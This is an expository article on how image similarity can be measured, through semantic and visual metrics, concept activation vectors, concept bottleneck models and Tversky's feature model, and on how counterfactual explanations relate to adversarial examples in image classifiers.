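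Part of the weakness comes from the visual measures. The five semantic measures had an average correlation of 0.89 with each other, but the five visual measures averaged only 0.17. The networks' confusions alone had a correlation of 0.39 with semantic similarity, so the result depends heavily on how visual similarity is measured. The strongest disagreements between visual and semantic similarity all paired the class "forest" with an animal that people usually photograph in front of trees. WordNet puts forests and deer far apart, but a photo of a deer in a forest shows both. Brust and Denzler suggest that the link between visual and semantic similarity might be stronger if whole descriptions replaced single labels.

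A more recent experiment shows that much also depends on how "semantic" is defined. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from which they had removed the original object. They tested 35 networks on 953,862 of these pictures. For each picture, they measured the distance between the class of the pasted object and that of the object it replaced. A classifier's last layer has one list of weights for each class, and they defined the distance between two classes as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their lists, averaged over ten classifiers after putting them on a common scale.

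From the nearest classes to the farthest, accuracy fell by 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on the network. The fall averaged 14.5 points, and about 10 points remained after the researchers allowed for the objects' size and position and for some backgrounds and cut-outs being harder than others. They then sorted the same pictures by other definitions of distance:

| How the distance between two classes is defined | Average accuracy from the nearest classes to the farthest |
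|---|---|
| Class weights of ten image classifiers | Falls by 14.5 points |
| Class weights of a layer trained on DINOv2 embeddings | Falls by 10.2 points |
| Similarity of the classes' images by DINOv2 embedding | Falls, then ends 2.2 points above the start |
| Similarity of the class names by CLIP's text network | Falls, then rises above the start |
| Steps in the WordNet hierarchy | Falls, then rises |

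The second and third rows use the same embeddings from DINOv2, a successor to DINO. In the second, a layer trained with class labels weights the numbers in the embedding by how well they separate the classes. The third leaves them unweighted. The third definition correlates better with the original than the second does (0.43 against 0.24), but leads to a different conclusion about the networks. A moderate correlation between two measures therefore does not guarantee that one can replace the other. The definition that gives the steepest fall is also the closest to what classifiers are trained to do, and Bersch and colleagues acknowledge that they have not compared it with human judgements of similarity.

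### Alike in relations among the parts

Every measure so far compares images by their attributes, such as colour, shape or kind of object. Two images can also be alike in how their parts relate. *Relational Visual Similarity* (Nguyen, Mo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a row of matches at successive stages of burning and a row of bananas at successive stages of ripening. The objects differ in shape and category, but both images show one thing changing over time.

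To measure whether images share a relation, the researchers used captions that leave out the objects, such as "transformation of {subject} over time". Such a caption is hard to write from a single image, because one image doesn't show which details are incidental. The researchers therefore collected 532 groups of images that shared a relation, had a model write one caption for each group, and checked the captions by hand. They trained a captioning model on these groups and used it to label about 115,000 images. They then built the similarity measure, relsim, by training a vision-language model (a network that takes both images and text) with CLIP's loss to bring each image close to its caption.

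For each of 1,000 test images, every measure picked the most similar image from a collection of about 28,000. GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024, then rated how similar the two images were in their underlying logic, from 0 (not similar) to 10 (highly similar). It was told to disregard colour and shape. The average ratings were 4.56 for LPIPS, 5.14 for DINO, 5.91 for CLIP and 6.77 for relsim. Training CLIP and DINO on the same captions raised their ratings, but they stayed below relsim's.

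GPT-4o's average rating was near the middle of the scale even for the images that LPIPS picked, so the order of the measures is more informative than their scores. Another limitation is that the test images came from the same filtered collection as relsim's training images, from which a program had removed more than 99% of candidates as lacking an interesting relation. People supported the ranking, though not overwhelmingly. They preferred relsim's image in 42.5% to 60.7% of about 900 responses per rival measure, and some of the remaining responses were ties.

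Nguyen and colleagues also note that one image can contain several relations, and that it is an open question how a user should specify the intended one. For example, the picture of the matches might just as well be grouped with a picture of people lined up by height. Relational similarity is therefore ambiguous in the same way as attribute similarity.

### Measures that take the respect as an input

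Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026), in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, address the ambiguity by having the user state in words which aspect to compare. They generated 24,342 sets of three images and asked people which image was the odd one out in a named aspect, such as lighting, pose or background. Five people voted on each combination of set and aspect, for a total of more than a million votes. If at least three of the five couldn't tell, the researchers dropped that aspect for that set.

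Their measure, TPIPS, is a vision-language model that takes two images and a phrase and outputs a similarity. Training turns the three similarities within a set into a prediction of the odd one out. The more alike two images are, the likelier it is that people chose the third. For images 1, 2 and 3 and an aspect c, the predicted probability that image 1 is the odd one out is

$$p(1 \mid c) = \frac{\exp(s_{23}/\tau)}{\exp(s_{23}/\tau) + \exp(s_{13}/\tau) + \exp(s_{12}/\tau)}$$

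where s is the similarity of two images in that aspect and τ controls how sharply the prediction favours the largest value. Take the zebra photo, the horse and the striped sofa. If the aspect is "surface pattern", the similarity might be 0.9 for the zebra and the sofa and 0.2 for the other two pairs. With τ at 0.25, the horse is the odd one out with a probability of 0.89. If the aspect is "background", the zebra and the horse should have the high similarity, and the sofa becomes the odd one out.

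LPIPS and DreamSim give the same answer whatever the aspect. The table shows how often each measure's choice matched that of a randomly chosen person:

| Measure | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3% |
| LPIPS | 46.2% |
| DreamSim | 50.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best existing model tested | 58.4% |
| TPIPS | about 64.7% |
| Two people with each other | 67.5% |

DreamSim's score of 50.5% on this test is consistent with its 96% on its own data. This test has three possible answers and the votes are often split, so no measure could come close to 96%. The lower score still shows that an overall judgement of similarity helps little when the question is about lighting or pose.

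A model can score higher than the agreement between people shown in the last row. If four of five people choose the same image, two people drawn at random agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), but a model that always picked the majority's choice would match a random person 80% of the time. TPIPS may therefore have more room to improve than the 2.8-point gap suggests. On images from 17 programs not used in its training, TPIPS scored 10 points below the agreement between people, while the best existing model scored 15.8 points below it.

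Specifying which aspect to compare does not fully exclude other aspects either. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the reference image shows a pair of ducks and the aspect is the number of objects. TPIPS gives other pairs of ducks a higher similarity than pairs of other objects, although all the images show two objects. A vision-language model proposed the aspects in the training data, so the data may lack aspects that such models tend to miss.

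A measure based on captions can show in what respect two images are similar. *Interpretable Measures of Conceptual Similarity by Complexity-Constrained Descriptive Auto-Encoding* compares two images through the best description of each at a given level of complexity, measured as the number of bits needed to encode the text. The distance at that level is how much worse each image fits the other's description than its own. In the paper's example, "A red car" fits both a red Ferrari and a small red Fiat, so the distance is zero at low complexity. The distance starts to grow when the descriptions become "a Ferrari" and "red Fiat 500 car", and the best description of both together is "Italian car brand". The area under the curve of distance against complexity gives a single number if someone needs one, but the descriptions show what the images have in common and how they differ.

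One method compares images through text descriptions of varying length. On image pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5, it reached a rank correlation of 0.81 with the ratings, and CLIP reached 0.72. An earlier method that also works through text did as well as this one, so the advantage over CLIP seems to come from using descriptions and not from varying their length.

The measured similarity also depends on what the captioning model is asked to describe. One example uses a photograph of Notre-Dame, a pointillist painting of it, and a pointillist painting of a boat on the Seine. The first two are closer when the model is asked to describe content, and the last two are closer when it is asked to describe style. The paper also proves that the measure has to depend on a choice of this kind. If the program that turns descriptions back into images can adapt perfectly to any image,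 the distance between every two images is zero. Some images are closer than others only if someone chooses a restriction on the allowed descriptions.

### Which properties people and networks weigh

Odd-one-out choices can also reveal which properties people use when they aren't told which aspect to compare. Psychologists have collected millions of these choices for THINGS, a set of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. Statistical models can explain the choices with a few dozen dimensions. Each object has a value on each dimension, and two objects are similar if they have high values on the same ones. People can usually name a dimension, such as "animal" or "round", after looking at the objects with the highest values on it.

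Florian Mahner and three colleagues applied the same analysis to a network in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2025). They compared a classifier's embeddings to pick the odd one out, extracted the dimensions behind these choices, and asked people to label each dimension as visual, semantic or a mixture. People's choices depended mostly on semantic dimensions, while the network's depended mostly on visual ones. Some of the network's dimensions seemed to match a human one but, on closer comparison, responded to different images. The main analysis used VGG-16, a classifier from 2014, so the size of the difference may not carry over to current networks.

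In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025), Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues found that newer networks' embeddings reflect fine distinctions better than broad ones. People judge two animals to be more similar to each other than to a vehicle even if the animals look nothing alike, but the embeddings often don't place the animals closer together. The researchers then trained the networks further on similarity judgements generated by a model fitted to human choices, which brought the networks closer to people at every level of abstraction.

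Networks therefore seem to give visual properties more weight than people do, at least in the distances between their embeddings. The embeddings still contain information about meaning, since a single layer that Bersch and colleagues trained on DINOv2's embeddings picked the right class out of 1,000 for 81.2% of images. But comparing embeddings directly mixes this information with everything else the network encodes.

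### Why one score cannot name the respect

Cosine similarity combines all the entries in two lists into one number, so the score alone doesn't show which concepts two images share. Compared with the zebra photo on all five concepts, the line drawing and the brown horse both scored 0.77. The drawing shares the photo's species and stripes, while the horse shares the grass and is also a photograph.

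Even a measure that matched human judgements perfectly would give the drawing and the horse the same score if people on average found them equally similar to the zebra photo. Splitting the score into its parts doesn't help much with a real embedding, because it has hundreds of unnamed entries and most of them respond to a mixture of properties. To learn anything about stripes from the score, someone first has to find what in the embedding corresponds to "striped" and measure it separately.

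## How a named concept connects images inside a classifier

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in a network's embedding space that represents a concept. An analyst finds it by giving the network examples of the concept. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced CAVs and used them to rank images by how strongly their embeddings point in the concept's direction, and to test whether moving in that direction raises the score for a class.

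### From example images to a direction

To build a CAV for "striped", an analyst collects photos of striped things and a set of random photos. The network computes an embedding for each photo at one chosen layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to find the flat boundary that best separates the two groups of embeddings. The CAV is perpendicular to this boundary, points towards the striped side and usually has a length of 1.

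Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, the first high for stripes and the second high for upholstery. The embeddings of photos of striped shirts, fences and zebras average (4, 0), and those of random photos average (0, 0). The boundary is then roughly the line where the first number equals 2, and the CAV is (1, 0). Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a CAV usually combines many of them.

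The network stays unchanged, and the concept doesn't have to be one of its classes. For some concepts, Kim and colleagues needed only 30 pictures from an image search. They also tested how well the linear classifiers separated held-out examples. Colours were easy to separate at every layer, while objects and people became easier to separate in later layers. An analyst should therefore probably use a later layer for a "sofa" CAV than for a "red" one. Other methods first extract directions without labels, then name them.

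### Sorting images by a concept

An image's alignment with a concept is the cosine similarity between its embedding and the CAV:

$$\mathrm{alignment}_C(x) = \frac{f_l(x)\cdot v_C}{\lVert f_l(x)\rVert\,\lVert v_C\rVert}$$

Here f_l(x) is the embedding of image x at layer l, and v_C is the CAV for concept C. If the zebra photo has the embedding (4, 0), the striped sofa (3, 4) and a plain sofa (0, 4), their alignments with "striped" are 1, 0.6 and 0. Sorting by alignment therefore puts the striped sofa next to the zebra, and the plain sofa last. Comparing the embeddings directly groups the two sofas together, because their cosine similarity is 0.8, while the similarity between the zebra and the striped sofa is only 0.6.

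Kim and colleagues sorted pictures using CAVs learned from other pictures. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV learned from photos of CEOs, the top three all showed pinstripes. When they sorted pictures of neckties by a CAV learned from photos of female models, the top three all showed women wearing neckties.

The "CEO" CAV presumably encodes the suits and ties that appear in many photos of CEOs, so it links those photos to pictures of pinstriped cloth by clothing, not by occupation. Kim and colleagues suggest sorting pictures to find such biases in the example photos. A few top-ranked pictures are enough to reveal a bad CAV, but not to establish that a CAV is accurate across a whole collection.

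### Testing whether a concept raises a class score

Sorting shows which images share a concept, but the classifier may not use that concept to choose a class. Suppose the two-number network computes its "zebra" score as twice the first number minus the second, and its "sofa" score as twice the second number. Moving any image by 0.5 in the "striped" direction adds 1 to its zebra score and doesn't change its sofa score. The zebra photo and the striped sofa share the concept, but it helps explain only the zebra's label.

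Kim and colleagues call this rate of change the conceptual sensitivity of a class to a concept. If h_k is the score for class k as a function of the embedding, the sensitivity for image x is

$$S_{C,k}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{h_k(f_l(x)+\epsilon v_C)-h_k(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_k(f_l(x))\cdot v_C$$

The gradient ∇h_k lists how fast the class score changes with each number in the embedding. In the example, the sensitivity to stripes is 2 for "zebra" and 0 for "sofa". Testing with CAVs (TCAV) then summarises a whole class by the share of its images with a positive sensitivity:

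$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{|\{x\in X_k : S_{C,k}(x)>0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

The TCAV score is the fraction of a class's images for which moving the classifier's internal activations towards a concept raises the score for that class. If moving towards "striped" raises the zebra score for 85 of 100 zebra photos, the TCAV score is 0.85.

The TCAV score counts only the sign of each sensitivity, so a concept that barely raises the zebra score for every photo gets a 1, the same as one that raises it a lot. If the class scores are weighted sums of the chosen layer's embedding, the gradient is the same for every image, and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. At earlier layers, it can take values in between.

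Even a meaningless set of photos produces a CAV, because a linear classifier will find some boundary. Kim and colleagues therefore rebuilt each CAV, typically 500 times, with different random photos as the negative examples. They kept a concept only if its TCAV scores differed consistently from 0.5. For example, "dotted" had a high score for zebras at one layer but failed this test.

In two widely used networks, the surviving concepts included stripes for zebras, red for fire engines and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. The concept "female" was also highly relevant to the class "apron", although nobody had trained the networks to recognise gender.

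A controlled experiment gives better evidence that the scores reflect what a network uses. Kim and colleagues wrote the class name as a caption at the bottom of photos of zebras, taxis and cucumbers, then trained four networks, each with a different share of the captions replaced by random words. They tested each network on photos without captions to estimate whether it relied on the picture or the caption. The TCAV scores closely followed these estimates for taxis and cucumbers, the two classes with reported results. The result is harder to extend to stripes and grass because a real photo doesn't separate so neatly into two cues that a network might use.

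TCAV can also help explain a mistake. Kim and colleagues applied it to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For images of grade 1, the network was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade, and it often graded these images as 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the network to give the aneurysms less importance for grade 1.

### Networks that predict the concepts first

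TCAV has to discover what role a concept plays in an existing network. A concept bottleneck model gives the concepts a fixed role from the start, because it predicts them first and computes the class from those predictions alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write it as

$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c)$$

where g turns image x into a list of concept scores and f turns this list into the output. The list is the image's concept vector. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) uses the same two-part design, with one detector per concept and a second model that maps the concepts to a label.

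A bottleneck model that uses the concepts "striped", "hoofed animal", "grass" and "line drawing", in that order, would represent the zebra photo as (1, 1, 1, 0) and the horse photo as (0, 1, 1, 0). Changing "striped" from 1 to 0 in the zebra's vector makes it identical to the horse's, so the model would then have to give both images the same output. Even without such a change, it would have to give the striped sofa and a striped shirt the same output, because both have the vector (1, 0, 0, 0). The model can only tell two images apart if they differ in at least one of the listed concepts.

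In practice the scores are fractions, which can carry more information than a yes or no. Researchers have also questioned whether the scores represent their concepts at all, for example in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021).

Koh and colleagues trained bottleneck models to predict 112 attributes of a bird, such as wing colour and beak shape, and then use them to identify its species from 200 options. When they trained the two steps separately, the models misclassified about 24% of the birds. Training them together reduced this to 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for a conventional network. On knee X-rays, where the models used ten concepts such as bone spurs to predict the severity of arthritis, they did at least as well as a conventional network.

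The bottleneck models got about 3% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 9% for linear classifiers that read the same attributes from a conventional network's embeddings, much as a CAV does. A network that wasn't trained on a concept may not encode it clearly enough for a linear classifier to find.

A user can also correct a concept and see how the prediction changes. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with their true values. On the X-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. But for a model whose training gave the concept labels too little weight, the corrections slightly increased the error, presumably because its "bone spur" score no longer quite matched what a radiologist means by the term.

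Koh and colleagues also tested whether the bird models depended on the background. They pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, using a different kind for each species during training, and then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The conventional network misclassified 62.7% of the test images, and the bottleneck models 48% to 50%. Several species share an attribute such as black wings, so it appears against several backgrounds during training and the model is less likely to associate it with one of them. An attribute that occurred in only one species would not have this advantage.

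The bird attributes are limited as a way to connect individual images because every photo of a species has the same target concept vector. The original labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows were labelled as having black wings, they gave every crow that label, even in photos where the wings were hidden. The X-ray labels describe individual images, so two knees with the same grade can have different concept vectors.

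### How the list and its weights decide the grouping

We can compare concept vectors by cosine similarity, just like the earlier lists of 1s and 0s. On the four concepts above, the vectors are:

| Image | Striped | Hoofed animal | Grass | Line drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, zebra photo | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B, zebra drawing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C, horse photo | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D, striped sofa | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

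The horse is closest to the zebra photo, with a cosine similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.67 for the drawing and 0.58 for the sofa. Named concepts remove the dependence on pixels, but they don't guarantee the grouping a person had in mind.

Someone looking for zebras does not care about the setting or the medium. Removing "grass" and "line drawing" from the list puts the zebra drawing first. Keeping all four concepts but doubling the value of "striped" also puts it first, and moves the horse from first place to last.

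Amos Tversky proposed a more general way of comparing lists of features. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, argued that people often compare things by matching features and not by measuring a distance between points. If X and Y are the sets of features that images x and y have, his contrast model gives their similarity as

$$S(x,y) = \theta f(X\cap Y) - \alpha f(X\setminus Y) - \beta f(Y\setminus X)$$

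The first term covers the features that the images share, the second covers those that only x has, and the third covers those that only y has. The function f measures how prominent the features are, and in the simplest case it counts them. The weights θ, α and β set how much each term matters. If shared features have a weight of 1 and unshared features have a weight of 0.5, the zebra photo and the horse have a similarity of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.

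| Measure | B (drawing) | C (horse) | D (sofa) | Closest to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, all four concepts | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.58 | C |
| Cosine, without grass and line drawing | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 | B |
| Cosine, with "striped" doubled | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.82 | B |
| Tversky, shared 1 and unshared 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | C |
| Tversky, shared features only | 2 | 2 | 1 | B and C tie |

The drawing and the horse share equally many concepts with the zebra photo, so they tie in the last row. The horse is more similar to the photo under cosine similarity and in the fourth row because the photo has all of the horse's concepts but lacks the drawing's "line drawing" concept. Whether that difference should count depends on the purpose of the comparison. To explain a classifier, an analyst could weight each concept by how sensitive the class score is to it.

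Unlike cosine similarity, Tversky's formula also lets similarity depend on the direction of the comparison. If people attend mostly to the thing they are asked about, α is larger than β. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the horse's similarity to the zebra is 2 − 0.2 = 1.8, but the zebra's similarity to the horse is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2.

People show this asymmetry. In one of Tversky's experiments, 66 of 69 students preferred the statement "North Korea is similar to China" to "China is similar to North Korea". In another, people saw two letters in quick succession and judged whether they were identical. When a letter was compared to one that contains it, such as F to E, they wrongly judged the two identical in 17.1% of trials. When the comparison was reversed, they did so in 12.4%. *Relationships Between Perceived Features and Similarity of Images* (2007) points out that many image search systems nevertheless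 use geometric measures whose assumptions people's judgements don't satisfy.

Tversky also tested whether counting features can predict similarity. He had 48 people rate the similarity of every pair among 12 vehicles, and 40 others list each vehicle's features. The ratings correlated at 0.68 with the number of shared features and at −0.36 with the number of unshared ones. An unweighted count of shared features therefore accounts for nearly half of the variation in the ratings.

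The formula still needs a list of features, which is not given in advance. Tversky thought that people extract a short list of relevant features for each task from everything they know about an object. *On the similarity of features*, a critique of his model, argues that people identify features by judging similarity, so nobody can define features independently of context. The same problem affects CAVs. An analyst who collects 30 photos for "striped" has already decided that a zebra, a shirt and a fence are similar in the relevant way.

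### How the example images shape a concept

Suppose all the striped examples for the two-number network are photos of striped sofas, with an average embedding of (4, 4), and the random photos still average (0, 0). The linear classifier can now separate the groups by stripes, upholstery or both. A typical classifier would use both and give a CAV of about (0.71, 0.71), which the analyst would still call "striped".

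| | CAV from varied striped objects | CAV from striped sofas only |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment of the zebra photo | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Alignment of the striped sofa | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Alignment of a plain sofa | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| Sensitivity of the "zebra" score | 2.00 | 0.71 |
| Sensitivity of the "sofa" score | 0.00 | 1.41 |

With the second CAV, a plain sofa scores as high for "striped" as a zebra does. Stripes also seem to raise the network's sofa score, although the network's calculation hasn't changed. A concept learned only from images that look alike can therefore encode their shared appearance, and it then groups new images by that appearance even though its name suggests a shared meaning. Varied positive examples reduce the problem. Adding plain sofas to the negative examples would also help, because upholstery would no longer distinguish the positive examples from the negative ones.

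Real CAVs also depend on the choice of examples. *Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) reports a test in which two CAVs for "stripe" were each built from a separate random draw of 30 positive and 30 negative images. The cosine similarity between the two was only 0.73, and such disagreement was common across the 170 concepts checked. The two sets of CAVs also produced very different concept rankings when used to explain the same predictions. Some concepts are hard to separate whichever images are drawn. For example, most photos of grass are green, and many photos chosen to illustrate "green" contain grass.

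Collecting suitable photos takes time, so some researchers generate images instead. In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) tested whether generated images give the same CAVs as real ones. They gathered 3,860 real images for 41 concepts, including textures, materials and objects, and generated 200 images per concept with each of three image generators. They then built CAVs from the real and the generated images in four classifiers.

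The average cosine similarity between the real and generated CAVs was 0.54 for two of the generators and 0.59 for the third. It varied widely between concepts, from 0.70 to 0.82 for "guitarist" but never above 0.31 for "cast iron". Real images are an imperfect standard too, since two draws of real images for "stripe" agreed only to 0.73 in the earlier experiment. The two studies used different networks and methods, so the gap between 0.73 and these averages is only a rough guide to how much using generated images adds to the disagreement.

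The generated images were also more alike than the real ones. Astolfi and colleagues compared images of the same concept by their CLIP embeddings and found an average similarity of 0.74 for real images and between 0.86 and 0.91 for generated ones. CAVs built from different subsets of the generated images also agreed more closely with each other. A narrow set of examples can produce this agreement just as well as a reliable concept can. The fixed prompts may explain some of the uniformity, because the one for textures specified a realistic close-up in which the concept fills or dominates the frame.

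The difference also affected the explanations. Astolfi and colleagues scored how much each concept contributed to a related class, such as "striped" to "zebra". They then removed the concept from the class images with an image editor and recomputed the scores. On average, the scores changed by 0.031 with CAVs from real images, but by only 0.013 to 0.016 with CAVs from generated images, which were therefore about half as sensitive to the concept's removal. The study tested three generators with one set of prompts, and better prompts might narrow the gap.

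### Directions taken from text

Kim, Oh and colleagues avoid example images altogether. Their method, CounTEX, takes a concept's direction from CLIP's text network. It embeds the phrase "A photo of object" and a second phrase that also contains the concept word, subtracts the first embedding from the second, and rescales the result to length 1:

$$v_C = \frac{t_C - t_0}{\lVert t_C - t_0\rVert}$$

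Here t₀ is the embedding of the neutral phrase and t_C is the embedding of the phrase with the concept. Adding a concept to the list takes only a word.

A concept's direction lies in CLIP's embedding space, but the classifier under study usually has its own embedding space. CounTEX therefore trains one small network to translate the classifier's embeddings into CLIP's space and another to translate them back. To explain a prediction, it translates the image's embedding into CLIP's space and adds a weighted sum of concept directions. It then translates the result back and adjusts the weights until the classifier outputs a chosen target class. Penalties keep the change small and most of the weights near zero. The final weights form a counterfactual explanation in terms of concepts.

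A classifier labelled a photo of a hippopotamus "rhinoceros". According to CounTEX, correcting the label required adding the concept "water" and subtracting "field". The researchers replaced the photo's background with water in an image editor, and the classifier then labelled it correctly. The training photos had often shown hippopotamuses in water and rhinoceroses in fields, so the classifier had apparently connected this hippopotamus to the rhinoceroses by their surroundings.

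CounTEX also separated "green" from "grass" in an example where an earlier method based on image-derived CAVs had not. In explaining why a photo of a green apple was not classified as a strawberry, the earlier method gave a large weight to "grass", although the photo contained none. CounTEX gave the largest weight to "green". CLIP's training captions presumably mention green things in many settings, but directions derived from text can still reflect associations in those captions.

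Kim, Oh and colleagues also compared the two methods on animals and birds, using existing lists of each class's attributes. A good explanation for changing "zebra" to "polar bear" should rank attributes that only polar bears have above those that only zebras have. They measured how often a randomly chosen pair of these attributes, one from each group, was in the right order. Guessing would give 50%. Across three classifiers and two datasets, CounTEX scored 73% to 81% and the earlier method scored 58% to 71%. But the attribute lists describe the animals, not the classifier's calculations, so if a classifier recognised polar bears only by snow, a faithful explanation would score badly on this test.

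The explanations barely changed when the researchers reworded the phrases, which is an advantage over CAVs that shift with each draw of images. But this consistency doesn't show that the translation between the two spaces preserves everything the classifier uses. Translating embeddings into CLIP's space produced an error of 0.22 to 0.25, while two different images of the same class typically differ by 0.68 on the same scale. A translated embedding is therefore much closer to the right image than to another of its class, but it loses some detail.

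### Searching tissue images by concept

Pathologists have used CAVs to specify which similarities matter in an image search. They sometimes look for similar past cases when a diagnosis is difficult, but the most similar image overall may match the wrong feature. Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, built SMILY, a tool that lets pathologists adjust the search. It represents each image as an embedding of 128 numbers and returns the images whose embeddings are closest to that of the query.

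For each concept, such as "fused glands", the tool has a slider that moves the query's embedding along the CAV:

$$q' = q + s\,v_C$$

Here q is the original embedding, s is the slider setting and q′ is the new query. With s at 0.5, the search returns the nearest neighbours of the point half a unit from q towards fused glands. A negative setting moves the query away from the concept. Changing s does not alter the network or the stored images.

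Pathologists chose the concepts, and two pathologists labelled which concepts appeared in 100 images. A CAV trained on 20 labels had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with one trained on all the labels for that concept. If the 20 were part of the full set, the shared examples would have made the two CAVs more alike. Two CAVs trained on separate sets of 20 would probably be less similar.

The sliders changed the results as intended. Cai and colleagues tested four concepts on 40 query images. Two pathologists, who didn't know which results came from the slider, rated how strongly each concept was present on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 5.4 with the slider and 2.6 without it, and the slider increased the concept's presence in 99% of cases. Another tool let users pick good examples from the results and search for more like them. On the same queries, its average rating was 4.6, and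 it increased the concept's presence in 82% of cases. The chosen examples sometimes contained several features, so the search could return images that matched the wrong one. One user noticed that all of his examples had a lot of stroma, the supporting tissue around the glands, and solved the problem by moving a slider instead.

A CAV can still pick up a visual resemblance that its name doesn't suggest. At its highest setting, the "fused glands" slider returned some images of benign stroma, whose small dots look like extremely fused glands. Pathologists found the match jarring because the two conflict biologically. Cai and colleagues suggest including such look-alikes among the negative examples, which would push the CAV away from the dots.

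The opposite direction also confused users, who expected "fewer fused glands" to return separate glands but sometimes got results with no glands at all. The negative examples had only lacked fused glands, so the CAV did not distinguish between separate glands and none. The researchers fixed this by using the opposing concept as the negative examples. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues had already proposed such relative CAVs for closely related concepts, for instance by contrasting striped textures with dotted and meshed ones.

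Twelve pathologists then used SMILY and a conventional search tool on difficult prostate images. They rated the images they found with SMILY as more useful for diagnosis (4.7 versus 3.7 out of 7), and all twelve preferred SMILY. It also let them crop the query and search by example, so these results can't be attributed to the sliders alone. Diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly between the tools, but the study was too small to detect a subtle difference.

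Several participants were reassured when each refinement returned more images with the diagnosis they suspected. Cai and colleagues warn that this could encourage confirmation bias. A pathologist who suspects grade 4 prostate cancer can move the slider towards fused glands, a feature that helps distinguish grade 4 from grade 3, and the search will return more grade 4 images whether or not the patient has grade 4 cancer. One participant asked how much of the result came from his own interpretation, which is hard to tell once the query has moved away from the patient's image.

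## Comparing images by written descriptions of what they show

SMILY's sliders move a query through a network's embedding space, so they depend on the network's internal computations. An analyst can instead compare images without looking inside the network, by writing down what each one shows and comparing the descriptions. The difference between two descriptions can serve as a counterfactual explanation, for example that a classifier would have labelled a bedroom "veterinarian's office" if there had been a cat in it. Describing the difference in words also avoids a problem with measuring it in pixels.

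### One calculation, two very different results

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, begin with a bank that refuses someone a loan. A counterfactual explanation might be that the applicant earns £30,000 and would have received the loan with an income of £45,000. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had proposed explanations of this kind for people affected by automated decisions. To find one, a program looks for the closest input x′ that gets a different output:

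$$\min_{x'} \; d(x,x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y' \neq f(x)$$

Here f is the classifier, x is the original input, y′ is the desired output and d is a distance. For a loan application, x lists things like income and debts, while for an image it lists pixel values. The solution for an image is usually an adversarial example, so the calculation that explains the bank's decision gives a baffling result for a photograph. Browne and Swift call this contrast the explanatory divide.

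Browne and Swift (2020) argue that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are solutions to the same problem, and that neither the choice of distance measure nor the idea that adversarial images are unreal accounts for the difference between them. They conclude that the difference comes from what the changed numbers mean to the person who receives the explanation. "Income" means something to a loan applicant, but the redness of one pixel means nothing to someone asking why a picture was labelled "building". An image classifier would need an explanation in terms such as "hubcaps", and Browne and Swift doubted that anyone could reliably find such terms inside a network.

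### Testing the premises

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, disputes the first premise by imagining a classifier that is always right. The closest image to a handwritten 3 that gets a different label might then be a 9 that looks much like the 3. This image is not an adversarial example, because an adversarial example has to be misclassified. The same calculation can therefore return either an adversarial example or a correctly classified image. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (2022) also makes a more limited claim than Browne and Swift, identifying conditions under which popular methods for generating counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are equivalent.

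The objection corrects the premise, but the problem remains because real image classifiers make mistakes. Freiesleben also explains why searching for the closest input with a different label tends to find these mistakes. Training pictures fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel grids, and pictures of different classes lie far apart in it. The closest input with a different label is therefore likely to fall outside the regions the training pictures cover, where the classifier's output is unreliable. Such an input often still looks like a realistic picture.

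The second premise answers a suggestion by Wachter and colleagues, who thought that research on adversarial examples used the wrong distance measures because most of them favour tiny changes to many pixels, while an explanation should mention only a few things. Browne and Swift reply that other researchers have fooled networks by changing a single pixel. In most of the pictures tested, changing one pixel could switch the label to at least one other class. A change can therefore involve very few pixels and be easy to see without explaining anything.

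This reply covers only distances computed from pixels. Freiesleben considers it an open empirical question whether a better distance would return fewer adversarial examples. Browne and Swift's own proposal can also be read as a new distance that counts changes in concepts.

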